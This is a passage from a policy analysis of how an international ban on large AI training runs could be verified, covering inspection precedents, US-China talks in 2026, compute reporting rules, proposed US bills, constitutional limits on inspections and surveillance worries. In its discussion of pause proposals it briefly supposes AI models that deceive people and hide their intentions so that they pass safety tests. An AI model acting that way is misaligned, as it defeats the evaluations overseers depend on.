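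That may be enough if the limit is very high. If only a few dozen enormous sites could finish a forbidden run in a reasonable time, a treaty could put inspectors at each of them, much as at Votkinsk. Lower limits would soon require an impractical number of inspectors. By estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, posting 30 resident inspectors at every data center above 10 megawatts would take between 10,000 and 40,000 people. The organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 100 inspectors.

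### Who inspects whom

The inspection arrangement at Votkinsk was typical of treaties between two countries. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In two-country treaties, the countries inspected each other in 95 percent of the inspection arrangements. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international organization 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for two-country treaties.

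Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that there is strong precedent for an international inspectorate in an AI treaty with many members. The comparison with two-country treaties supports that conclusion, but the figure also means that more than half of the arrangements in larger treaties had no such inspectorate. The percentages record only what negotiators chose, so they do not show which choice caught more violations.

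The practical argument for international inspectors is more convincing. Hundreds of countries cannot easily organize inspections of one another, and governments find it harder to dismiss an international organization's findings as politically motivated. International inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other.

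The database has ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means and seven that forbid concealment from them, all in two-country treaties. In the INF Treaty and several others, each side accepted that the other would watch from space and promised not to obstruct it. An AI treaty could forbid its members to blind satellites or disguise a data center's cooling equipment. Such a rule would make hidden sites easier to find without inspecting anyone else, though a government building a secret data center would presumably break it too.

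Andersson Sundén and colleagues see three ways the comparison with AI fails. The most serious is that AI hardware has so many lawful uses. Sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous. This contrast is slightly overstated, because the chemical weapons treaty also covers phosgene, which factories use to make plastics. Inspectors also wouldn't have to judge danger if the ban were based on total FLOP, though they would still have to find out how much computation went into training.

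Pay is another difficulty. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But matching those salaries for 100 inspectors would cost $50 million to $300 million a year, little compared with the cost of the data centers. It would be harder to reassure companies about inspectors who used to work for a competitor or might later join one.

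AI also changes faster than older weapons. The 1997 procedures for chemical weapons inspections still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect procedures for AI inspections to need continual revision because the technology changes every 6 to 24 months.

One proposal for a treaty with many members is a permanent monitoring network inspired by the one for nuclear tests. It would collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with readings that operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit sites where something looked odd. The network would be organized like the test-ban network but would be far more intrusive, because electricity and cloud records describe what customers are doing, while a seismometer records movements of the ground.

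They would also let unusual computing activity trigger a challenge inspection automatically. Governments have been reluctant to accuse a violator with a powerful ally, and an automatic rule would make an accusation unnecessary. But it would send inspectors to lawful sites whenever the detector raised a false alarm, and no official could call off the visit.

### What the United States and China have agreed

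A training ban would need to include at least the United States and China. The two governments announced talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks the talks among the summit's most important results, but warns that worries about access, verification and security could easily disrupt them. Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that some earlier attempts at talks turned into an airing of grievances and others broke down over unrelated issues.

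The agreement became more specific in September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. The two sides set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due by November, and agreed to create a channel to communicate about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House had announced that both sides would use "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, but only the American statement does; the Chinese statement uses "AI".

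The agreement left unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

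In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). There was no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

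Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterward that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control or suppress the technology. Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

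The published terms include no verification. They set no limit on training and require no declaration of chips and no inspections. Each government chooses what to report through the incident channel, so a government that receives no report cannot tell whether an incident has occurred. The military promise would be even harder to check than a limit on training, because an army could easily write a record of human approval afterward.

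Some people want the talks to go further. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. China already has something to build on, since its regulators require companies to register and test models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes. But those regulators answer to the Chinese government, and neither government has offered to let the other check its domestic enforcement.

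### Working on verification before there is a treaty

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve researchers from the United States, China and Europe published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum, a group that promotes international cooperation on AI safety. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify. They start by turning general goals like "minimum guardrails" into concrete claims that somebody can check. "No training run above 10²⁶ FLOP" is already concrete enough.

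Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways to check claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Of the methods already proposed for data centers, interviews would probably count as oversight, zero-knowledge proofs as proof, and network taps as infrastructure.

Their claims about feasibility are modest. The methods differ in maturity, and finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research, tests, and discussions with governments and companies. Their work is meant to prepare for more capable AI that may need more ambitious controls, so negotiators could not adopt it as a plan now.

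The United States and China could begin with joint research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. In the experiment, each country let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its own test site. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

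Like a training ban, that treaty limited the size of an otherwise lawful activity. American and Chinese engineers could try something similar by using instruments from both countries to measure the same harmless training run at a site built for the purpose. They would learn how accurate the instruments were without seeing anyone's commercial model. But success would show only that the instruments work when the operator cooperates.

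Bucknall and colleagues worry that even joint research could advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. They still consider verification one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. Researchers can develop a meter on small models that are already public, and both sides need to understand the meter before they can trust it.

### Inspectors as spies

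A government that opens a site to inspectors from a rival country has to assume that some of them work for the rival's intelligence service. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also help the other side attack or catch up. At Votkinsk, the negotiators could avoid this problem because the length of a missile's second stage was enough to identify it, and the Soviet Union could reveal that length without giving away how the missile worked.

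When negotiators cannot separate inspection from spying, they may settle for a narrower ban. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments at the time could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered no more than three because he suspected that the inspectors would be spies. The treaty they signed with Britain in 1963 left underground tests lawful and banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

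AI companies have more to lose from an inspection than a missile plant did. An inspector could look at a missile in an open canister without being able to take it, but one who gained access to a model's weights could copy the entire product. The risk would be greater for the country with the better models. Bessent has called America's technological lead its best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and a government that believes this is unlikely to give Chinese inspectors access to American models' weights.

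China has its own reason to avoid even a simple count of chips. An accurate registry would include smuggled chips, which could help the United States identify who had evaded its export controls and perhaps how. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government also tightened its rules on chips in foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese customers, AsiaOne reported. Chinese companies that declared what they rented abroad would help enforce those rules. A treaty could offer an amnesty for declared chips, but the United States would have to accept that the smuggling had worked.

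Writers in the United States and China hope that cryptographic checks, which keep models and data private, can keep inspections from being used for espionage. An article in Lawfare makes this case for a treaty between the two countries. Dong makes a similar case for checking the safety of AI models in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* favors much broader access. Inspectors would work beside employees, question them and examine research projects as well as hardware. The article compares this to the supervision of banks and nuclear power plants. But bank examiners normally work for the bank's own government, and an American company that accepted an American official in its research laboratory might still refuse a Chinese one.

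Fear of espionage can therefore keep formal inspections narrow, but it also makes governments rely more on their own spying. It could even prevent an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten, whose analysis is mainly technical, acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may become obstacles before technical limits do.

An early agreement between the United States and China might follow the 1963 treaty by banning only training runs so large that satellites and a few site visits would probably reveal them. That would keep verification narrow. But after 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and kept developing new weapons, and AI developers could respond to a similar ban by getting more out of smaller training runs.

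## Computing reports and a proposed superintelligence ban in American law

The United States has already tried to track only the largest training runs, without a treaty or a ban. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers and from the owners of very large computer clusters. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

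### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

Biden required reports from American companies under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. His measures on cloud services relied on existing emergency powers over dealings with foreigners.

| Who had to act | What triggered the duty | What the government would learn |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | A training run above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences | Training plans, security measures, who held the weights, safety test results |
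| Owners of large clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center, with fast internal links | Location and total computing power |
| American cloud companies | A foreign customer training a very large model | Who the customer was, and details of the run |
| Foreign resellers of American cloud services | Any account opened by a foreign customer | The customer's identity |

The number of chips in a reportable cluster depends on which operations are counted, which the order did not specify. A cluster needs 50,000 H100s to perform 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second, or about 101,000 to perform that many 16-bit operations. Nvidia also advertises a peak rate that assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros, and at that rate 25,000 chips would be enough for the 8-bit operations. The Commerce Department excluded that rate when it proposed a permanent reporting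 rule in September 2024.

Since 50,000 H100s can finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, the list of clusters would have included most of those able to work that fast. It would have left out a group of 4,000 H100s, which needs a year. A developer using those chips still had to report the run, but if it didn't, the government would have had no record of the machines.

The department expected no more than 15 companies to meet either threshold, so this was about as narrow as reporting on large training runs can be.

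### Who would have been identified anyway

Owners had to report a cluster regardless of what it was used for. A company that used 50,000 H100s to choose advertisements would have appeared on the same list as one training a chatbot. But the government would have learned only where the cluster was and how fast it could run.

The lower threshold for biology affected much smaller organizations. Sixteen H100s can reach 10²³ FLOP in about three months, so a well-equipped university laboratory could have had to report a model trained on DNA or protein sequences. Biden's advisers worried specifically that such models might help someone design a pathogen, but the example shows how quickly a reporting rule becomes broader once it has to cover a danger that needs little computing.

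Cloud customers would have been by far the largest group. In January 2024, the department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer and collect their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The proposal set no minimum amount of computing, so a student in Nairobi who rented one small server for a website would have had to identify herself. Americans would have had to answer some questions too, since a company cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

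These identity checks were designed mainly to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers, not for AI. They came from an order that Trump signed on January 19, 2021, which stayed in place when Biden's order was revoked.

A cloud company could find large training runs while ignoring nearly all its customers. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 35 million H100-hours, which would cost $70 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. But a violator could split the run across a hundred accounts at several companies, spending $700,000 through each. Somebody would then have to discover that one person controlled all the accounts. This is the best argument for checking identities well below the limit, though it doesn't justify checking customers as small as a student.

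### Europe's reliance on developers' own figures

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training such a model remains legal, but the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

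The developer works out the FLOP figure itself. One standard method multiplies the number of parameters, or weights, by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Each weight takes about two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05×10¹¹ × 1.56×10¹³ ≈ 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP

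The Commission's guidelines accept estimates accurate to within 30 percent. Its officials can check the multiplication in seconds, but they have to trust the token count unless they ask for records. They can demand those records, as well as access to a model to evaluate it. Developers who break the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. The Act does not create a register of chips or clusters that officials could use to find developers they don't already know about.

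California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, uses Biden's figure of 10²⁶ and also relies on developers to apply it to themselves.

Self-reporting probably works well enough for companies that sell their models, because customers and competitors would notice a powerful model that nobody had reported. This is weak evidence that self-reporting could enforce a ban, because a European developer that reports a run of 3×10²⁵ FLOP takes on some paperwork, whereas under a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP it would be admitting that it broke the law.

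### What the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill contains a permanent ban defined by what an AI system can do and a temporary pause defined by how much computation went into training it.

Sanders and Casar changed the definition of superintelligence between their one-page summary and the bill they later introduced. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill covers systems that outperform humans in most domains, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

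The earlier wording might have covered models already on sale. The later wording sets a higher threshold, but a regulator would still have to decide which tasks count and how to compare a machine with a person.

The pause is much easier to define. It would apply immediately to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. It would also have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

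Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 50 times the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the pause would stop any company from training another model on that scale. About 4,800 H100s could reach the threshold in a month, and 400 could reach it in a year.

The proposal would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. Read literally, a ban on systems able to deceive people could cover many existing chatbots, so its scope would depend heavily on how the department wrote the tests.

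### How the department would check

Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the bill would require AI companies to give the department's head complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. Officials could also adjust the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changed.

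That is far more access than the pause alone needs, which would require only a trustworthy FLOP total for each run. Inspectors need access to the laboratory because of the ban on superintelligence, since they have to test what a model can do and perhaps what it could do after some further training. The sponsors' summary describes monitoring systems at every stage of their life and supervising the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

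Hardly any of this helps to find a developer who stays hidden. The summary includes no register of chips and no search for undeclared sites. The proposal relies on deterrence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Wilkins adds that some employees could face ten-year bans from the industry. Such penalties might work well on large American companies, whose staff could report a violation, but they would not deter a foreign government.

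The power to lower the threshold matters because it could extend the rules to smaller companies without a new vote in Congress. A threshold that kept pace with the progress the MIRI draft assumes would drop from 10²⁵ to about 10²⁴ in two years. Companies a tenth as large would then have to give the government complete access to their systems.

Casar said some people in the tech industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek one, and Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi. But the pause would take effect regardless of the talks, so the United States could inspect its own companies closely without learning more about China's.

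The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). That Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and unfinished bills lapse with it. Democrats won a majority in the November elections, and Wilkins describes growing support for the bill among them, though the party's moderates have not committed to it. A reintroduced version would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

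### Other bills that would watch AI companies

A 2025 bill before the U.S. Congress, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar figure. It would also let an official propose a new definition. A model bill from 2024, which thezvi examined in *RTFB*, had already combined permits for AI developers with monitoring of their hardware.

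The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI abilities grow. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the bill was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Unlike the American inspectors at Votkinsk, the evaluators would be inside the facilities from the start. They would work for the same government that regulates the company, so they would raise fewer fears of foreign spying and more about trade secrets.

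Sanders has also proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards. Verifying compliance would require very little inspection, because anyone with satellite images could check for construction. But the moratorium would block a great deal of lawful computing, and existing data centers could keep training models of any size.

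### Whether export control could produce a chip registry first

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is the bill that comes closest to creating a chip registry. Its purpose is to stop chip smuggling to China, not to ban AI training. As introduced, it would require exported AI chips to have some way of confirming their location. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere else or that someone had tampered with it. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

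The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) also concerns exports of advanced chips. Bipartisan sponsors introduced it in the Senate in April 2026, and it went to the Banking Committee. Each bill will expire at the end of this Congress unless it becomes law first.

An export registry would be missing many of the chips that matter for enforcing a training ban. It would omit chips that stay in the United States, including many owned by the largest American companies. It would also omit smuggled chips, at least those that went abroad before the location checks began.

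Other laws could fill part of the gap. Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer want AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Fifty megawatts is roughly what 50,000 H100s draw, which is almost exactly the size of cluster that Biden's order covered. An official could make a fair guess at a site's computing capacity from its power use.

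Smuggling law, environmental law and rules against hackers could therefore together produce a rough registry, even if no legislator voted to create one. It would be good for finding large sites and known exporters, but it would not include the clusters of 16 chips in the MIRI draft unless somebody had exported them legally.

### Legal limits on inspections

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away an OSHA inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner. But the Court also made such warrants fairly easy to get, because an inspector does not need evidence against a particular business if a neutral plan selected it. Parshall's random visits to businesses with high electricity use might well qualify for a warrant,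 though visits based on an official's hunch would be harder to justify.

Some industries get less protection because the government has long regulated them closely. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, and struck down a city rule that made them show police their guest registers on demand without a chance to object first to a neutral decision-maker. A cloud company's customer list resembles a hotel register. If Congress required AI developers to have charters, the developers might come to count as closely regulated, but even then a law would have to limit the inspections, so a right of "complete access" looks vulnerable.

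When Congress put the Additional Protocol into American law in 2006, it let officials ask a court for an administrative warrant if an owner refuses to admit IAEA inspectors. An AI treaty could use the same procedure, though the delay might give a company a few days to hide things.

Customers have less protection than the companies that serve them. Under *United States v. Miller* (1976), people generally cannot object when a bank hands over their records. The Supreme Court made an exception for long-term phone location data in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), but it is unclear whether detailed logs of cloud use would qualify. Foreign customers abroad generally have no Fourth Amendment rights.

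A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the city of Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when it recorded household power use every 15 minutes. The court allowed the search because the city wanted the data to run its grid and was not looking for crimes, but said it might rule differently if police could easily get the data. Using power records to find hidden chips would be a search for violations from the start. In 2025 a California court ruled against the Sacramento utility that had been giving police lists of heavy electricity users, finding that routine requests for whole areas were not part of an ongoing investigation.

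Satellite searches face few such obstacles. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that environmental officials could photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant.

The right against self-incrimination could also weaken a registry. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for possessing an unregistered short-barreled shotgun, because registering it would have meant admitting a crime. Someone who personally owned smuggled chips might raise the same defense, but a company could not, because corporations have no right against self-incrimination.

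### Limits on reusing the data

The Fourth Amendment mainly controls how officials obtain information. Once they have it lawfully, other statutes decide what they may do with it.

Most of those statutes guard against publication, so they would protect a company's information from competitors much more than from other federal agencies. Companies that reported under Biden's order could ask for confidential treatment, and the Defense Production Act makes it a crime to disclose such information unless the president decides that national defense requires it. The Trade Secrets Act punishes federal employees who disclose business secrets without legal authority.

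Census law is stricter and forbids officials to use a company's answers for anything except statistics, so even the tax authorities cannot see them. A chip registry could not copy that rule exactly, because its purpose would be to catch violators, but Congress could limit the data's use to enforcing the training ban and keep other agencies out. Export-control law keeps license applications from the public but lets enforcement agencies share them, and a registry that grew out of chip exports would start under those looser rules.

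## Whether chip controls amount to a surveillance state

Some opponents of chip controls say the controls would create a surveillance state. They use the phrase for several different worries. Governments might monitor data centers, people's own computers or AI researchers. A later government might also remove the legal limits on reusing data and misuse a system that an earlier one built for good reasons. Public debate tends to treat these worries as one, although a person can dismiss one and take another seriously.

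### Bostrom's argument about cheap catastrophes

Much of the argument goes back to a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom supposes that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not remove all of those from circulation, and punishment would not deter the few people willing to destroy a city whatever happened to them afterward. If only one person in a million felt that way, there would be about 8,000 of them worldwide. The police would have to stop them all beforehand, which would mean watching everybody.

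Bostrom describes a possible surveillance state in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, software looks for suspicious behavior, and officers review whatever it flags. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global economic output.

The case for closely monitoring citizens depends on cheap ingredients and on preparations that nobody would notice. A large training run is neither cheap nor easy to hide yet. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million, and the chips come from a handful of suppliers. Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as a different kind of danger, created by a few powerful actors with strong reasons to take risks. He thinks closer monitoring of citizens might do little to prevent it and could make conflict between states worse. Governments would instead need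 a way to enforce agreements with one another, which could mean inspecting a small number of sites very thoroughly.

He also discusses targeted measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that other people would not need their own synthesis machines. Keeping AI chips in registered data centers and renting them out is much the same idea. But he warns that such measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

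For AI, that could be a short time. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, the $70 million run would cost about $860,000 after four years and $11,000 after eight. If it fell tenfold a year, the run would cost $7,000 after four years. A model of that size may not be dangerous, since training Grok 4 took about five times as much computation. But if one were, chip controls would stop being enough at about the time an ordinary person could afford to train it, and Bostrom's argument for watching everybody would then apply.

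Bostrom does not say that governments should build such a system. He leaves open whether any invention will be that dangerous, and says he has not weighed all the arguments against mass surveillance.

### The fear of a permanent pause

Opponents of a global AI pause warn that enforcing it could lead to tyranny. They reason that a pause lasting decades would have to hold in every country, because any country that broke it could become enormously rich. Governments have failed to shut down tax havens, where the reward for defecting is much smaller. As training became cheaper, enforcement would have to extend to smaller computers, and then to researchers who share better methods. Eventually only something like a world government could enforce the pause, and that government might become a tyranny nobody could remove. Some of these critics consider this a catastrophe on the scale of those a pause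 is meant to prevent.

Critics also doubt that a short pause would stay short. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for a planned three months, then later abandoned nuclear power completely. An AI pause might be just as hard to end, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe. If a model can hide its intentions, passing a test doesn't prove its safety. Some pauses do end, however. Scientists who stopped certain genetic engineering experiments in 1974 resumed them after agreeing on safety rules the next year.

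The tax-haven comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country can become a tax haven just by changing its laws, whereas training a large model also requires chips. Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips to countries outside their proposed agreement, so members could enforce a training limit in those countries without governing their populations. That leverage may not last, since Ansari estimates that governments will lose much of it between 2032 and 2036. The warning about tyranny is therefore much more convincing against a pause of several decades than against a ban that lasts a few years.

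In March 2026, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *A bilateral AI pause?*, quoted five questions from the policy writer Dean Ball. Ball asks whether, if only the United States and China agreed to a pause, America would need capital controls to prevent investors from funding chip factories and AI laboratories elsewhere. He also asks whether it would have to revoke researchers' passports to keep them from leaving. He notes that autocratic governments commonly do both. His other questions include who would decide that the pause had achieved its purpose, and whether every country able to host large data centers would have to join.

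Milder measures already exist. Since January 2025, American rules have barred some investments in Chinese AI and chip companies without restricting investment abroad in general. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a license to help make advanced chips in China, but they can still travel there. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes paying researchers to work on something else, as the United States did with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

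How intrusive a government would have to be depends on what it bans. A narrow ban that limits training gives it little reason to stop researchers from moving abroad, because they would still need a lot of chips to exceed the limit. But a ban on research would make Ball's question about passports much harder to answer, because researchers can take their ideas anywhere.

### Alexander's defense of Plan A

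The dispute became more specific in July 2026 with the publication of Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Readers complained that the plan's chip rules would create a "global panopticon", and Scott Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. According to Timewell (2026), Alexander rewrote some sections of the scenario, so he is not a neutral judge.

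As Alexander describes them, the rules would apply almost entirely to companies:

- Chip factories, their customers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections.
- Customers would need permission to resell chips.
- Data centers would have to be very secure against hackers.
- Those that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of each run, and be able to prove what code they were running.
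- Eventually, either the United States or China could halt the chips at any time.

*Introducing Plan A* adds that each country could send auditors to the other's licensed data centers.

Alexander compares these controls to US regulation of Xanax, an addictive anxiety drug. Its manufacturers and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and the country has not become a police state. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. He guesses, very roughly, that the AI chip industry would move from about the 50th percentile of regulatory annoyance among American industries to the 95th. His own range was the 40th to the 75th percentile, and a chip expert he consulted said the 20th to the 95th.

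Alexander also notes that the Trump administration adopted some similar rules in January 2026, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. The rules require chip makers to check their customers' identities and to make sure those customers check the identities of their own customers. An outside laboratory also has to test the chips' performance. As far as he knows, none of the people warning about Plan A had objected to these rules.

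Alexander's argument is persuasive for large data centers. Banks, nuclear plants and drug factories have had inspectors for decades, and most people never meet one. But the comparison with drugs also supports the worry about surveillance, because pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that doctors across the state can consult, which therefore shows what individual patients take. Alexander himself mentions that the American ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches.

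How intrusively a drug law is enforced probably depends on how easily people can make or sell the drug outside the regulated industry. Police in Sacramento looked through household electricity records because people can grow cannabis at home. Chip controls could resemble the rules for Xanax as long as dangerous AI training requires a data center, but they could become more like the rules for cocaine once people can do that training at home.

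### Laptops, home servers and later hardware

Alexander says nobody would need a license for a laptop or phone. An H100 chip costs about $40,000, so cheaper devices don't contain one, and many small chips working together are far less useful than one would expect from their combined speed. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, and nobody could assemble that many in secret.

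The plan allows for limits on consumer hardware later. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might cap it and let manufacturers trade permits. They might also require a new kind of chip that cannot train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI causes an economic boom. Until the new chips were ready, he says, buyers would pay a tax but still wouldn't need a license.

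His date is based on how fast hardware production grows, but better training methods matter too. Plan A would deliberately slow improvements in those methods. If the computation needed to train a given model instead kept falling threefold a year, a model that takes 5 to 10 percent of the world's devices to train today would take roughly 0.1 percent of them in four years, even if production did not grow.

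Some readers of Astral Codex Ten were more worried about home servers than laptops. One had built a computer from old server parts, which become cheap as companies replace them. Today's AI chips may eventually be sold secondhand in the same way. Unless Plan A exempted old chips, a hobbyist who bought one would have to register and accept inspections, so the promise about laptops does not resolve this reader's concern.

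Another reader predicted that the definition of an AI chip would keep expanding. Wherever regulators set the limit, manufacturers would design a chip just below it. That chip would become the cheapest legal way to train AI, so regulators would lower the limit, perhaps until it covered ordinary computers. Others replied that regulators could leave a generous margin, and that laws often draw arbitrary lines. One cited the US limit on rodent hairs in apple butter. But chip makers would have a strong incentive to design up to a limit, while food producers don't profit from adding hairs.

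American export controls show that a rule about data center chips can reach consumer products within a year. After the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's fastest chips to China in October 2022, the company designed slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers. A year later, the government tightened the rules to cover those too. The new limit also covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, so Nvidia made a slower gaming card for China. Americans could still buy the original.

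Readers also doubted that anyone could make a useful chip that cannot train AI. Games and AI both rely on multiplying large grids of numbers, so a chip that allowed one and blocked the other might have to monitor what its owner was doing. A designer could make training slow instead of impossible, which might be enough. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021 with gaming cards that slowed down if they detected cryptocurrency mining. Miners had fully defeated the restriction by the next year.

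The worry about consumers is mostly about the future, because governments could enforce a high training limit today without monitoring home computers. Whether they could still do so in ten years depends on how quickly training becomes cheaper, and Alexander's redesigned chips are too speculative to count on.

### Access to people's conversations with AI

Monitoring data centers could affect ordinary people more directly if it let governments see what customers do there. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, warns that the plan would let government monitors read nearly all inference unencrypted through taps on optical cables. In the plan's scenario, people come to use AI for almost everything, from running a business to planning a political campaign, so access to inference would expose most of what they do.

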